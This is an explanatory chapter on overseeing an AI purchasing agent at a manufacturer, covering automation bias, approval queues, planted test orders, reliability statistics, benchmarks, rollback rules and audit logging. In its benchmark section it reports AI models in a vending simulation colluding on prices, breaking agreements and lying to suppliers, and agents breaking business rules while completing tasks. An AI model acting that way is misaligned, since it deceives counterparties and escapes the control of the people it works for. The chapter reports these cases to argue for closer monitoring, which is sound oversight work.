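Long before language models, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites a definition that covers both following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system didn't report it. An approval queue helps only with the first kind of error, because reviewers don't see orders the system failed to propose.

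In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias with complacency, which means monitoring a system too little. As *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises their work, inattention is central to both, and both tend to increase with workload. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and occurs in experts as well as novices. This is a problem for the manufacturer, because a buyer who sees one wrong order in a hundred has little reason to stay alert. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports from his own experiments that relying on a system's direct answers later made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

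Newer studies suggest that trained people are less prone to automation bias, though not immune. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found an automation bias rate of 9.0 percent in the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the American military academy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the errors larger. These percentages can't be compared with the testers' catch rate, since the 560 assessments include those where the AI advice was right.

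*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is the best reason to expect the manufacturer's buyers to do better than Anthropic's testers. Checking orders is also part of a buyer's job, while developers get permission requests in the middle of other work. Anthropic cautions that its findings on experience may not apply outside software, and finance was at most a few percent of the agent activity it examined. None of these studies measured how often buyers catch wrong purchase orders, so the manufacturer has to measure that itself.

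### Four ways to arrange approval

A company can have people approve every action, only the exceptions, or a whole plan at once, or it can have them review a sample afterwards.

| Arrangement | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | A few costly or irreversible decisions | Reviewers tire, and see one item at a time |
| Exceptions | Many routine decisions with clear warning signs | Nobody sees an error that the filter misses |
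| A batch or plan | Orders that depend on each other | A bad item can hide in a good total |
| A sample afterwards | Many cheap, reversible decisions | The first bad orders have already gone out |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software test different ways of approving an agent's actions. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

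In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, but the participants then approved 46 percent of the unwanted actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, mostly because they had set the rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. No real money was at stake, and some people joined the third group outside the random assignment. Still, the manufacturer shouldn't assume that a short list of exceptions will get careful attention. Each exception should come with the reason for referral, such as "price 12 percent above contract".

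People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of single requests. Users may reject a plan because they want a different one, so the gap doesn't prove that they catch more errors. But a planner looking at a month of motor orders together can see that they add up to more motors than the factory can fit. She should also be able to correct the plan. The Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon product that offers both simple confirmation and a mode in which the person changes the details before the agent continues.

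Reviewing a sample afterwards suits the small orders. Say a fault spoils one small order in ten, and a buyer checks ten small orders a day at random, catching 70 percent of the wrong ones she sees. Each check then has a 7 percent chance of finding the fault, and the chance of finding it within five working days is

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ = 97 percent,

assuming that each check is independent. This takes one hour a day. If suppliers accept cancellations for five days, the manufacturer can still undo some of the damage.

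The manufacturer could therefore have people approve medium and large orders, refer unusual small orders to a buyer, check a sample of the other small orders, and show the approver the daily totals before the 4 p.m. release.

### Empty approval and planted errors

The approval log can contain signs that a buyer is not reviewing orders carefully. Fifty careful reviews should take about five hours, but a buyer who approves 50 orders in 12 minutes has spent only about 14 seconds on each. Other signs are spending no more time on a 185,000 euro order than on a 6,000 euro one, and leaving the reasons field blank. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

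The approval rate is harder to interpret. If 1 percent of orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 percent, a difference of ten refusals in a month of 1,000 orders.

The manufacturer could measure how many errors the buyer catches by adding one deliberately wrong order a day to the approval queue, with faults like those it has seen before. This would cost 120 euros a month in review time. As in the trial of explanations, the buyer should not know which orders are tests, and no test order may reach a supplier. If she catches 14 of 20 in a month, or 70 percent, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. Three months at the same rate, 42 out of 60, would narrow the range to about 57 to 80 percent.

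The planted orders also help to estimate how many real errors get through:

real wrong orders ≈ real wrong orders caught ÷ catch rate.

If an approver catches 70 percent of the planted faults and seven real errors in the same month, there were probably about ten real errors, and three went out. This estimate works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones, so someone should update them as new faults turn up. The manufacturer should also plant some common-cause errors by showing the approver a test day on which every quantity is 20 percent too high, a test she passes if she holds the batch.

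Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of careful review. A buyer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors can protect the bonus by refusing any unusual order. The manufacturer should also count the good orders that buyers refuse, keep the results out of pay decisions, and respond to a falling catch rate with shorter sessions, rotation or training.

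If the catch rate stays near 20 percent even then, reviewing orders below 10,000 euros costs more than it saves. Pan notes that a company may still want a checkpoint for audit or accountability, even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, provided it can explain what risk the checkpoint controls. To prevent losses, the manufacturer would do better to tighten the weekly limit on those orders and have the buyer use the review time to check the totals.

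## Testing reliability before and after authority is granted

The manufacturer set its limits and review thresholds assuming that 1 percent of orders are wrong. Before the purchasing manager lets the system place small orders without approval, she needs evidence of the actual error rate. It makes sense to start with the cheapest and safest tests, since a system that fails on last year's records doesn't need a live trial.

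| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past data: the system plans last year's orders | Biased forecasts, wrong formulas, poor handling of seasons | How suppliers and rivals would have reacted |
| Simulated disruptions: testers feed faults to a copy | How the system responds to those faults | How often they happen, or faults nobody thought of |
| Shadow running: the system plans from live data but sends nothing | Late or messy data, disagreements with buyers | What its own orders would lead to |
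| Limited live trial: it orders some parts under a low cap | Real deliveries, invoices and supplier reactions | The effects of full volume |
| Wider authority: the cap rises in steps | The effects of volume | How likely a rare disaster is |

### Past data and simulated disruptions

In a back-test, the system uses past data to plan last year's orders, and testers compare its plans with what the factory actually used. The result is misleading if the data include anything that nobody knew at the time. Suppose the factory used 100 of a part each month through June and 200 a month from July. Using the records up to June, the system would forecast 100 for July, half of what the factory needed. If the data also include the average for the whole year, the system may forecast 150 and halve its error, but nobody could have known that average in June.

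A test on a past year's data can include information the system would not have had at the time, and this is easy to overlook. Staff may have corrected the stock records at the end of the year, so the test uses cleaner data than the system would have had. Developers may have tried 20 versions on the same year and kept the best. A language model may have learned about a port strike that year from its training data. Testers should therefore use the records as they stood on each day, hold back a few months of data until the developers have finished, and choose months after the model's training data ends.

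Professional researchers also make this mistake. In December 2025, the Princeton group that runs the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained test questions.

A back-test also assumes that nobody else would have responded differently to the system's decisions. If the system had bought five times as many motors in March, the supplier might have raised its price or run out, but the test uses the price on record.

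Testers can simulate events that last year's records don't contain, such as a lost shipment, doubled demand or a pack size changed from 12 to 1, and see what the system orders. They should also reword its instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. They made software tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and rephrased the requests. Most models coped well with the failures and the changed formats, but some were much more sensitive than others to rephrasing. An agent that handles "cancel the March delivery" correctly might mishandle "we won't need the motors in March after all".

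### Shadow running and a limited live trial

Shadow running reveals problems that don't show up in a tidy copy of old records, such as a stock count that arrives after the system has finished planning. At the manufacturer, it should last about two months, to cover two month-ends and allow goods with a three-week delivery time to arrive and go into use.

Because buyers still place the real orders, the system's mistakes never build up. If it proposes 500 brackets on Monday and the buyer orders 300, on Tuesday it plans from records that show 300. Even if its forecast is always 5 percent too high, the surplus it would have created never appears in the warehouse. The company can partly correct for this by keeping a second set of stock figures that assumes the system's orders were placed, but it has to guess how suppliers would have delivered.

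For the live trial, the manufacturer could assign a random tenth of its small-order parts to the system and leave the rest to the buyers. If buyers chose the parts, they might hand over the easy ones, which would make the system look better than it is. The trial would cover about 20 orders and 40,000 euros a day, with a hard limit of 50,000 euros a day. Even if one fault spoiled every order up to that limit, the company would lose 15,000 euros a day and take more than three months to reach the board's limit of 1 million euros.

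Suppliers can react only once the orders are real. A supplier that learns the release program accepts any price within 5 percent of the contract price may start charging 4 percent more.

A small trial can't show what happens at full volume, as Zillow found after its small pilots. The manufacturer should therefore move from a tenth of the parts to a quarter, a half and then all of them, staying at each step for at least one delivery cycle. The purchasing manager should write down the pass marks before she has any results to defend. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot.

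### What a clean record proves

At a 1 percent error rate, about 30 of 3,000 orders would be wrong, so the manufacturer can't expect a perfect record. But it can hope for no serious errors, such as orders that go to the wrong company or would stop a production line.

Suppose the system places *n* orders without a serious error. If each order has the same chance *p* of one, and the orders are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could still plausibly be, look for the rate at which so clean a record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

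(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the **rule of three**, a company that sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, takes the rule from the 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nobody has yet come to harm.

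| Rate to rule out | Clean orders needed | Time at 5,000 orders a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |

The company also has to wait, perhaps another three weeks, to learn whether the orders were right. If one serious error turns up, the company needs about 4,700 orders instead of 3,000 to show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000.

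The rule gives an upper bound, which can mislead people who use it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to include whatever else is known. Suppose an earlier version of the system made two serious errors in 4,000 orders. If the purchasing manager thinks that record still applies, she can combine it with the 3,000 clean orders. Two errors in 7,000 orders is about 0.03 percent, a more sensible figure for a budget than the rule's 0.1 percent.

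*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together exaggerates the risk further. If the manufacturer checks 3,000 orders for ten kinds of serious error and finds none, the bound for all ten kinds together is 0.1 percent, the same as the bound for each kind alone. Adding the ten separate bounds would give 1 percent.

A company cannot wait five years for a test result, and the model and the suppliers would have changed by then. Testing can measure ordinary errors but cannot establish how rare a disaster is, so hard limits have to contain the damage. Fixed rules are easier to test than a language model. A tester can try daily totals just below and just above the 500,000-euro limit, an order with no price, and two orders at the same moment. If the release program handles these cases correctly, that is better evidence that the limit works than thousands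 of ordinary orders that never come near it.

### When orders share a forecast

The 3,000 orders that the manufacturer places in 12 days may depend on just 12 daily forecasts, so they are not 3,000 independent trials. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of orders by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of orders in a day and ρ measures how far errors on the same day go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all or none). With 250 orders a day and ρ at only 0.05, this is 13.45, and the 3,000 orders count as about 223. The upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. If ρ were 1, the company would have only 12 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 22 percent. (With so few trials, 3/*n* is slightly too high.)

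For a fault such as a wrong pack-size table, it is more realistic to count each month as a trial than each order. After two years without a failure, or 24 trials, the monthly risk could still be about 12 percent. Without limits, a 12 percent chance of losing 12 million euros would cost 1.4 million euros a month on average. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent would take 300 months without a failure, or 25 years.

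The manufacturer can learn more from the same number of orders by spreading them over different suppliers, products and seasons.

### Long tasks and repeated tasks

An agent can be very accurate at each step and still fail often. If a purchasing task has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and each independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds

0.99²⁰ = 82 percent

of the time. To complete 95 percent of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right 99.74 percent of the time. Checks between the steps can help more than a slightly better model. If a check finds and corrects nine in ten of the errors at each step, the success rate for the task rises to 98 percent.

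The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. A misread stock figure at step 2 can spoil every later step, but a later step may also reveal the mistake in time to fix it.

An agent that completes a task 90 percent of the time has only a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for this called pass^*k*, the chance that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate for *k* = 2 is 28 ÷ 45, or 62 percent.

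An average of 90 percent could also mean that the agent always completes 90 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other ten. The share of tasks it completes eight times in a row would then be 90 percent instead of 43, and the manufacturer could give the other ten tasks to people. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of retail tasks on one attempt and about 25 percent eight times in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the eight-in-a-row figure would have been about 2 percent, so the model must have been far more dependable on some tasks than on others. Running each of its own tasks several times would help the manufacturer find out which ones it can hand over.

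Newer models are more accurate but not much more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

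### Benchmarks that resemble planning work

Public benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, can help the manufacturer decide which models to test. In *τ-bench*, a language model plays a customer, and the agent looks up and changes records while following a written company policy. The score depends mainly on whether the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore pass even if it broke the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

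The 2024 scores are out of date. Leading models now reach about 99 percent on a later telecoms version, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version set in a bank, where the agent has to find the relevant policy among about 700 documents. The average task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions, according to *τ-knowledge* by Sierra, the company that develops these benchmarks. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5 percent of tasks on one attempt, and only about 40 percent when it was given the right documents. Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of tasks, and 20.6 percent four times in a row. In independent tests, Qwen3.8 Max ranked first at the start of December 2026 with 51.3 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

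Applying a purchasing policy spread over hundreds of documents is a similar job. But *FraudBench* (2026) notes that the banking version tests whether an agent can complete legitimate requests, not whether it can resist fraud, which matters because a purchasing agent will receive emails from people posing as suppliers. Faults in the test also affect some scores. *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, though Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, as its announcement of *τ³-Bench* explains.

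AutomationBench tests AI models on office work. Zapier, a company that connects business software, built it from real patterns of work on its platform. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), models had to complete 657 tasks across 40 simulated applications. In July, the best model completed 48.6 percent of objectives without breaking a business rule, and every model broke some rules. Models completed about a third of the objectives in finance tasks and about 60 percent in support and operations.

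By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had scored 79.3 percent on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. It would have scored 94 percent if broken rules didn't count, so a vendor that reports only completed work could make an agent look much safer than it is. Counting only violations would also be misleading. Small models such as Gemma 3 27B had the fewest, at 0.00 per task, probably because they got little done. Each task also runs only once, so the scores don't show whether a model would succeed again.

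Tests of bookkeeping and financial analysis are less like planning, because one answer usually doesn't change the next problem. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions based on the work of junior financial analysts. In mid-2026, no model scored above 58 percent with partial credit, or 46 percent if every part of an answer had to be right. No model scored above 23 percent on financial modelling. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the best of 42 models scored 84.2 percent on general accounting tasks in August, but DualEntry sells accounting software and designed the test itself. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes an earlier test, AccountingBench, in which models were asked to close a real firm's books using a year of its finances. That is more like planning, because a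 mistake in January can remain in the books until December.

The benchmark closest to business planning is probably Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with failed deliveries, so its early mistakes affect its later choices. The score is the cash left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI says that even the top models make only a small fraction of that.

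In another version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other, so the test included rivals that react, which back-tests lack. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. A real company that fixed prices could face prosecution, so during the live trial the manufacturer should read what its agent writes to suppliers as well as check how much it saves.

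Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, lost money in its first phase because of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model and new instructions, tools and roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

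| Benchmark | What resembles planning | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench family | Following company policy, changing records | Forecasts, stock, lasting consequences |
| AutomationBench | Work across several business systems, with rules | Forecasts, repeated runs |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial models, precise figures | Actions and their results |
| AccountingBench | Errors that carry over between months | Decisions about the future |
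| Vending-Bench 2 | Stock, prices, suppliers, consequences over a year | Thousands of parts, factory limits, existing controls |

None of these benchmarks can replace a test on the manufacturer's own parts and suppliers. A model that follows policy poorly in a simulated bank will need tight limits in a purchasing department, but a high score doesn't show that it will notice a lost shipment of motors.

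### Monitoring after release

A test result applies to the system and conditions at the time of the test, so the manufacturer has to watch for changes in either. A forecast that runs 5 percent high on small orders loses about 120,000 euros a month. A monthly check is enough for that error, but the daily total needs checking every day.

These are the figures that the purchasing manager might watch:

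| Figure | Usual level | Investigate when |
|---|---|---|
| Parts whose forecast was too high | About 300 of 600 a month | Above 340 or below 260 |
| Medium and large orders that people override | 60 of 1,000 a month | Above 82 or below 38 |
| Orders that a hard limit blocks | 10 a week | Above 20, or none at all |
| Serious errors in small orders, including near misses | 1 a month | Every time |

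The ranges for forecasts and overrides extend about three standard deviations on each side, so chance alone will rarely set off an alarm. A rise in overrides may mean that buyers have found a fault, and a drop may mean that they have stopped looking. A week without blocked orders could mean that no order exceeded the limit or that the limit no longer works. Someone should send the release program a test order above the limit every week to check that it gets blocked.

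A near miss is an error that a control, or luck, stopped before it did harm. A warehouse worker who happens to question a delivery of 6,000 seals has found one. If controls stop nine serious errors in ten, the manufacturer will see nine near misses for every loss, so recording near misses reveals a problem much sooner than recording losses alone. People will report them only if they don't expect to be blamed.

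A change of model, prompt, tool or data source voids the earlier tests. If the system placed 3,000 clean orders with the old model and 500 with the new one, the bound on the new model's error rate is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percent, not 0.1 percent. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that even rewording a prompt can matter. For a small change of wording, the manufacturer could repeat the back-test and the disruption tests overnight, then run the system in shadow for a week. A new model should also go through the limited live trial again. The manufacturer should change one thing at a time so that it can tell what made the difference, which was not possible in Project Vend.

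A vendor may update its model without telling the manufacturer. The contract should require notice of updates, and the log should record the model version for every order. The manufacturer could also run the same 50 test cases every morning and look for a sudden shift in the answers.

### A rule for reducing authority

After a serious error, people who depend on the system will find reasons to give it another week, but a written rule is harder to argue with. In the manufacturer's rule, "trial level" means the system orders only a tenth of the small-order parts, up to 50,000 euros a day, and buyers order the rest.

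| What happens | What the purchasing manager does the same day |
|---|---|
| An order breaks a hard limit and still reaches a supplier | Stops the release program |
| Losses from one fault reach €250,000 | Stops the release program |
| Four or more serious errors, including near misses, in a month | Returns the system to trial level |
| Forecasts too high for more than 340 of 600 parts, two months running | Has a planner correct the forecast before the system uses it |
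| A new model comes into use | Returns the system to trial level until it passes its tests |

The purchasing manager can reduce the system's authority on her own, but restoring it should require the finance chief's agreement. The company must first find and fix the cause and repeat the tests. The system must then plan 3,000 small orders without a serious error. At trial level it places 20 orders a day and can plan the other 180 in shadow, so reaching 3,000 takes 15 working days.

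The threshold of four serious errors a month is a compromise between catching a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the system normally makes one serious error a month, chance alone will produce four or more in a month about once every four years. If the rate rises to four a month, the rule has an 81 percent chance of catching the change within two months. A threshold of three would catch it sooner but would raise a false alarm about once a year.

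The rule also works only if people can take over. Reading the other 180 orders takes nine hours a day, so the manufacturer should know in advance which buyers will do it and practise the change once or twice a year. A false alarm would cost about 6,750 euros in buyers' time over 15 working days, far less than the 2.4 million euros that a fault in all the small orders could cost in a month.

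## Keeping records that an auditor can use

The finance chief needs to know what went wrong before she agrees to restore the system's authority, and an auditor may ask about the same orders months later. A company can test whether its records are good enough by trying to explain one old order from them.

### Reconstructing one order

On 10 March, the manufacturer's system recommended buying 120 pumps at 125 euros each, or 15,000 euros in all. The buyer cut the order to 80. In September, an auditor asked why the company had bought 80. By then, the stock database showed September's stock, the vendor had replaced the language model, and the buyer had moved to another job.

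To answer, the company needs these records from March:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Data as it stood | 40 pumps in stock, 30 on order, price €125, read at 6:02 a.m. |
| Forecast | 190 pumps needed by the end of May, and the software version |
| Optimiser | Solver version, objective, and every constraint, such as room for 400 pumps |
| Language model | Version, settings, standing instructions and the full prompt |
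| Tool calls | Each request the agent made to other software, and the reply |
| Output | The recommendation and the note to the buyer, word for word |
| Rules applied | Supplier on the approved list: passed. Price within 5 percent of contract: passed |
| Decision | The buyer's name, the time, what her screen showed, and her reason: "customer has delayed 40 pumps until June" |
| Final action | The order that went to the supplier, and the supplier's confirmation |

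The auditor can use these to redo the calculation by hand. The system subtracted 40 and 30 from 190 to get 120, and the buyer took off another 40. If the company had kept only a link to the stock record, the auditor would see September's stock of perhaps 210 pumps, and the order would make no sense.

COSO is a joint body of five American accounting and audit associations, and many companies use its framework to judge their own controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) suggests a shorter list of records to keep for AI that affects important areas: prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, parameters and plugins. That list covers the language model, but the 120 came from a forecast and a solver, so the manufacturer needs records from those too.

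*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes recording an agent's objectives, constraints and permissions before it starts work. The paper's sample log, from an agent that writes emails, includes the model's name and the reason an approval rule applied. But the printed lines omit the full prompt and the finished email, so a reader could follow the process but not check the result.

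The manufacturer could repeat the exercise every quarter with ten orders, including an override, a blocked order and a small order that no person saw. Someone uninvolved in the orders should do the reconstruction, because the buyer would fill gaps in the record from memory.

### Why a rerun may differ

The auditor can rerun the forecast and the optimiser if the company has kept the data and the old software, though a solver may return a different plan when two are equally good. Rerunning the language model is less reliable because it normally picks each piece of text partly at random. Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* reports that the same prompt can produce very inconsistent outputs, so auditors who are used to consistent results find AI hard to test.

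Turning off the randomness may not be enough if the model runs on a vendor's servers. The servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which they add numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two words are almost equally likely, a small difference like this can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of its answer. The vendor may also have retired the March version.

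So the company has to store what the model wrote at the time. If the log records that the model recommended 120 pumps in March, a rerun in September can't confirm or disprove that, whether it recommends 120 pumps or 110.

### Complete, tamper-evident and attributable

A complete log has an entry for every order, including those that a rule blocked or a buyer refused. The release program, not the agent, should write the entries, and it should hold each order until its entry exists. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. The company should also compare the log with outside records. If the log shows 5,000 orders for March and suppliers confirmed 5,003, three orders reached suppliers by another route.

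A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a trace. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

The function *H* computes each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous fingerprint, and the result changes completely if even one character changes. If someone edits entry 212 to read 120 pumps instead of 80, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An administrator with enough access could recalculate them all, so the company should send the last fingerprint of each day to someone outside the IT department, such as its audit firm. Fingerprints don't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

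An attributable log shows which person or agent did what. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance at companies adding agents. The interviewees worried that agents usually run with their creator's access, so if a trainee used an agent the purchasing manager had created, the log would show the manager's name. Each entry should therefore record the agent's own account, the person who gave it the task, how each logged in, and what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

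Elsayed and Jones also report a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. Of these, 80.2 percent rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 percent said the same of audit trails. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure leaves out those who rated it critical, so it can't be compared with the other two. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They don't say how they chose the executives, when they asked them or how they worded the questions. The survey also measured how important executives consider these controls, so it doesn't show how many of them have the controls in place.

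Some interviewees called records of an agent's reasoning steps a "gold-mine" for finding faults. These records are worth keeping, but a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the order, so the company still needs the logged inputs.

Storage is cheap, since a company with 5,000 orders a month would add only one gigabyte of records monthly if each order's record took up 200 kilobytes, about 100 pages of plain text. Deciding what to record before anyone needs it is harder. COSO describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork" and says companies should keep more records for the uses that matter most.

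### When a plan reaches the accounts

A company's auditor is mainly concerned with its financial statements, and a planning system can affect them even if it never places an order.

One way is through the value of stock. A company can't carry goods in its accounts at more than it expects to get for them. Say the manufacturer holds 600 spare pumps that cost 125 euros each, and any it can't sell will fetch 25 euros as scrap. If it expects to sell 500, it has to write down the other 100 by 100 euros each, or 10,000 euros in all. If that forecast is 5 percent too high, at 525, only 75 pumps look surplus and the write-down is 7,500 euros, which is 25 percent too small.

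A purchase commitment can cause a loss before the goods arrive. Suppose the manufacturer has agreed to buy 1,000 motors at 185 euros each and can't cancel, but demand has collapsed and it now expects to recover only 150 euros on each. It generally has to record the 35,000 euro loss immediately. The accountants can't do that if they don't know about the contract because an agent agreed to it in an email that never reached the ordering software.

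Forecasts also support two larger judgements. In an impairment test, a company checks whether an asset such as a factory will bring in enough cash to justify its value in the accounts. In a going-concern assessment, management judges whether the company can keep paying its debts, usually over about the next year. COSO gives the example of a finance team whose AI cash forecast used payment terms from an outdated customer contract, which distorted its estimate of the company's future cash. If management had relied on that forecast to conclude that the company could pay its debts, the error would have affected the basis on which all the accounts were prepared.

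A system that supplies the forecast for a write-down, an impairment test or a going-concern assessment matters to the auditor, even though it only informs people, which is the lowest level of authority. A company therefore can't judge which systems matter to its auditor by whether they can act.

An agent can also do accounting work itself. KPMG distinguishes between tools that process transactions and tools that carry out controls. COSO describes an error by a transaction-processing tool at an unnamed company. The AI tool used past billing patterns to estimate costs not yet invoiced. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the tool stopped recording the monthly cost. Staff found the gap when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, and it contributed to an adjustment the following month.

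### Sarbanes-Oxley and AS 2201

If the manufacturer's shares trade in New York, it falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the company's **internal control over financial reporting** works. These controls are the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them.

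For that opinion, the auditor follows AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies. She starts with the accounts and identifies where a material misstatement, an error big enough to matter to investors, could arise. She then chooses the controls that deal with that risk and tests whether each would work if everyone followed it, and whether people or software carried it out properly.

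The company has a **material weakness** if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a material misstatement, and the auditor then can't call those controls effective. This applies even if the accounts are right, so the manufacturer could value its stock correctly and still have a material weakness because nobody can show how it checked the forecast.

A 2026 proposal would raise the threshold above which companies need the auditor's opinion on controls to 2 billion dollars of publicly held shares. CAQ (2026), an American audit-industry body, summarises a letter that calls this threshold too broad and the opinion an important protection for investors. If the change takes effect, a company the size of the manufacturer might no longer need the opinion, but its management would still have to assess the controls.

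### What 25 clean items show

An auditor may need only a few tests for a fixed automated control, because a program that blocks a daily total of 500,001 euros today will block it tomorrow. AS 2201 lets her skip the tests in later years if she confirms that nobody has changed the program and that the controls over changes and access still work, but she still repeats the full test from time to time.

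People are less consistent, so audit firms often test 25 or more examples of a control that someone carries out many times a day. If all 25 are right, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound *p* on the failure rate, here at 90 percent confidence instead of 95:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.10, so *p* = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) = 8.8 percent.

The auditor can be 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 9 percent. If the control covers the manufacturer's 4,000 small orders a month, it could still fail on up to about 350 of them. One failure among the 25 raises the upper bound to about 15 percent.

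| Failure rate to rule out, at 90 percent confidence | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 9 percent | 25 |
| 5 percent | 45 |
| 2 percent | 114 |
| 1 percent | 230 |

Neither approach works for an agent. It can answer the same question differently on different days, so one test isn't enough, and a sample spread over a year may mix two different models. Suppose the agent compares invoices with deliveries, and the auditor tests 20 matches from before a model update and 5 from after it. All 25 are right, but the five matches from after the update only show that the new model's failure rate is below 37 percent.

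An auditor might accept a clerk's work after checking 25 items, but it is much easier to test an agent on a larger sample. The company can run 230 old invoices with known answers through each new version in an evening.

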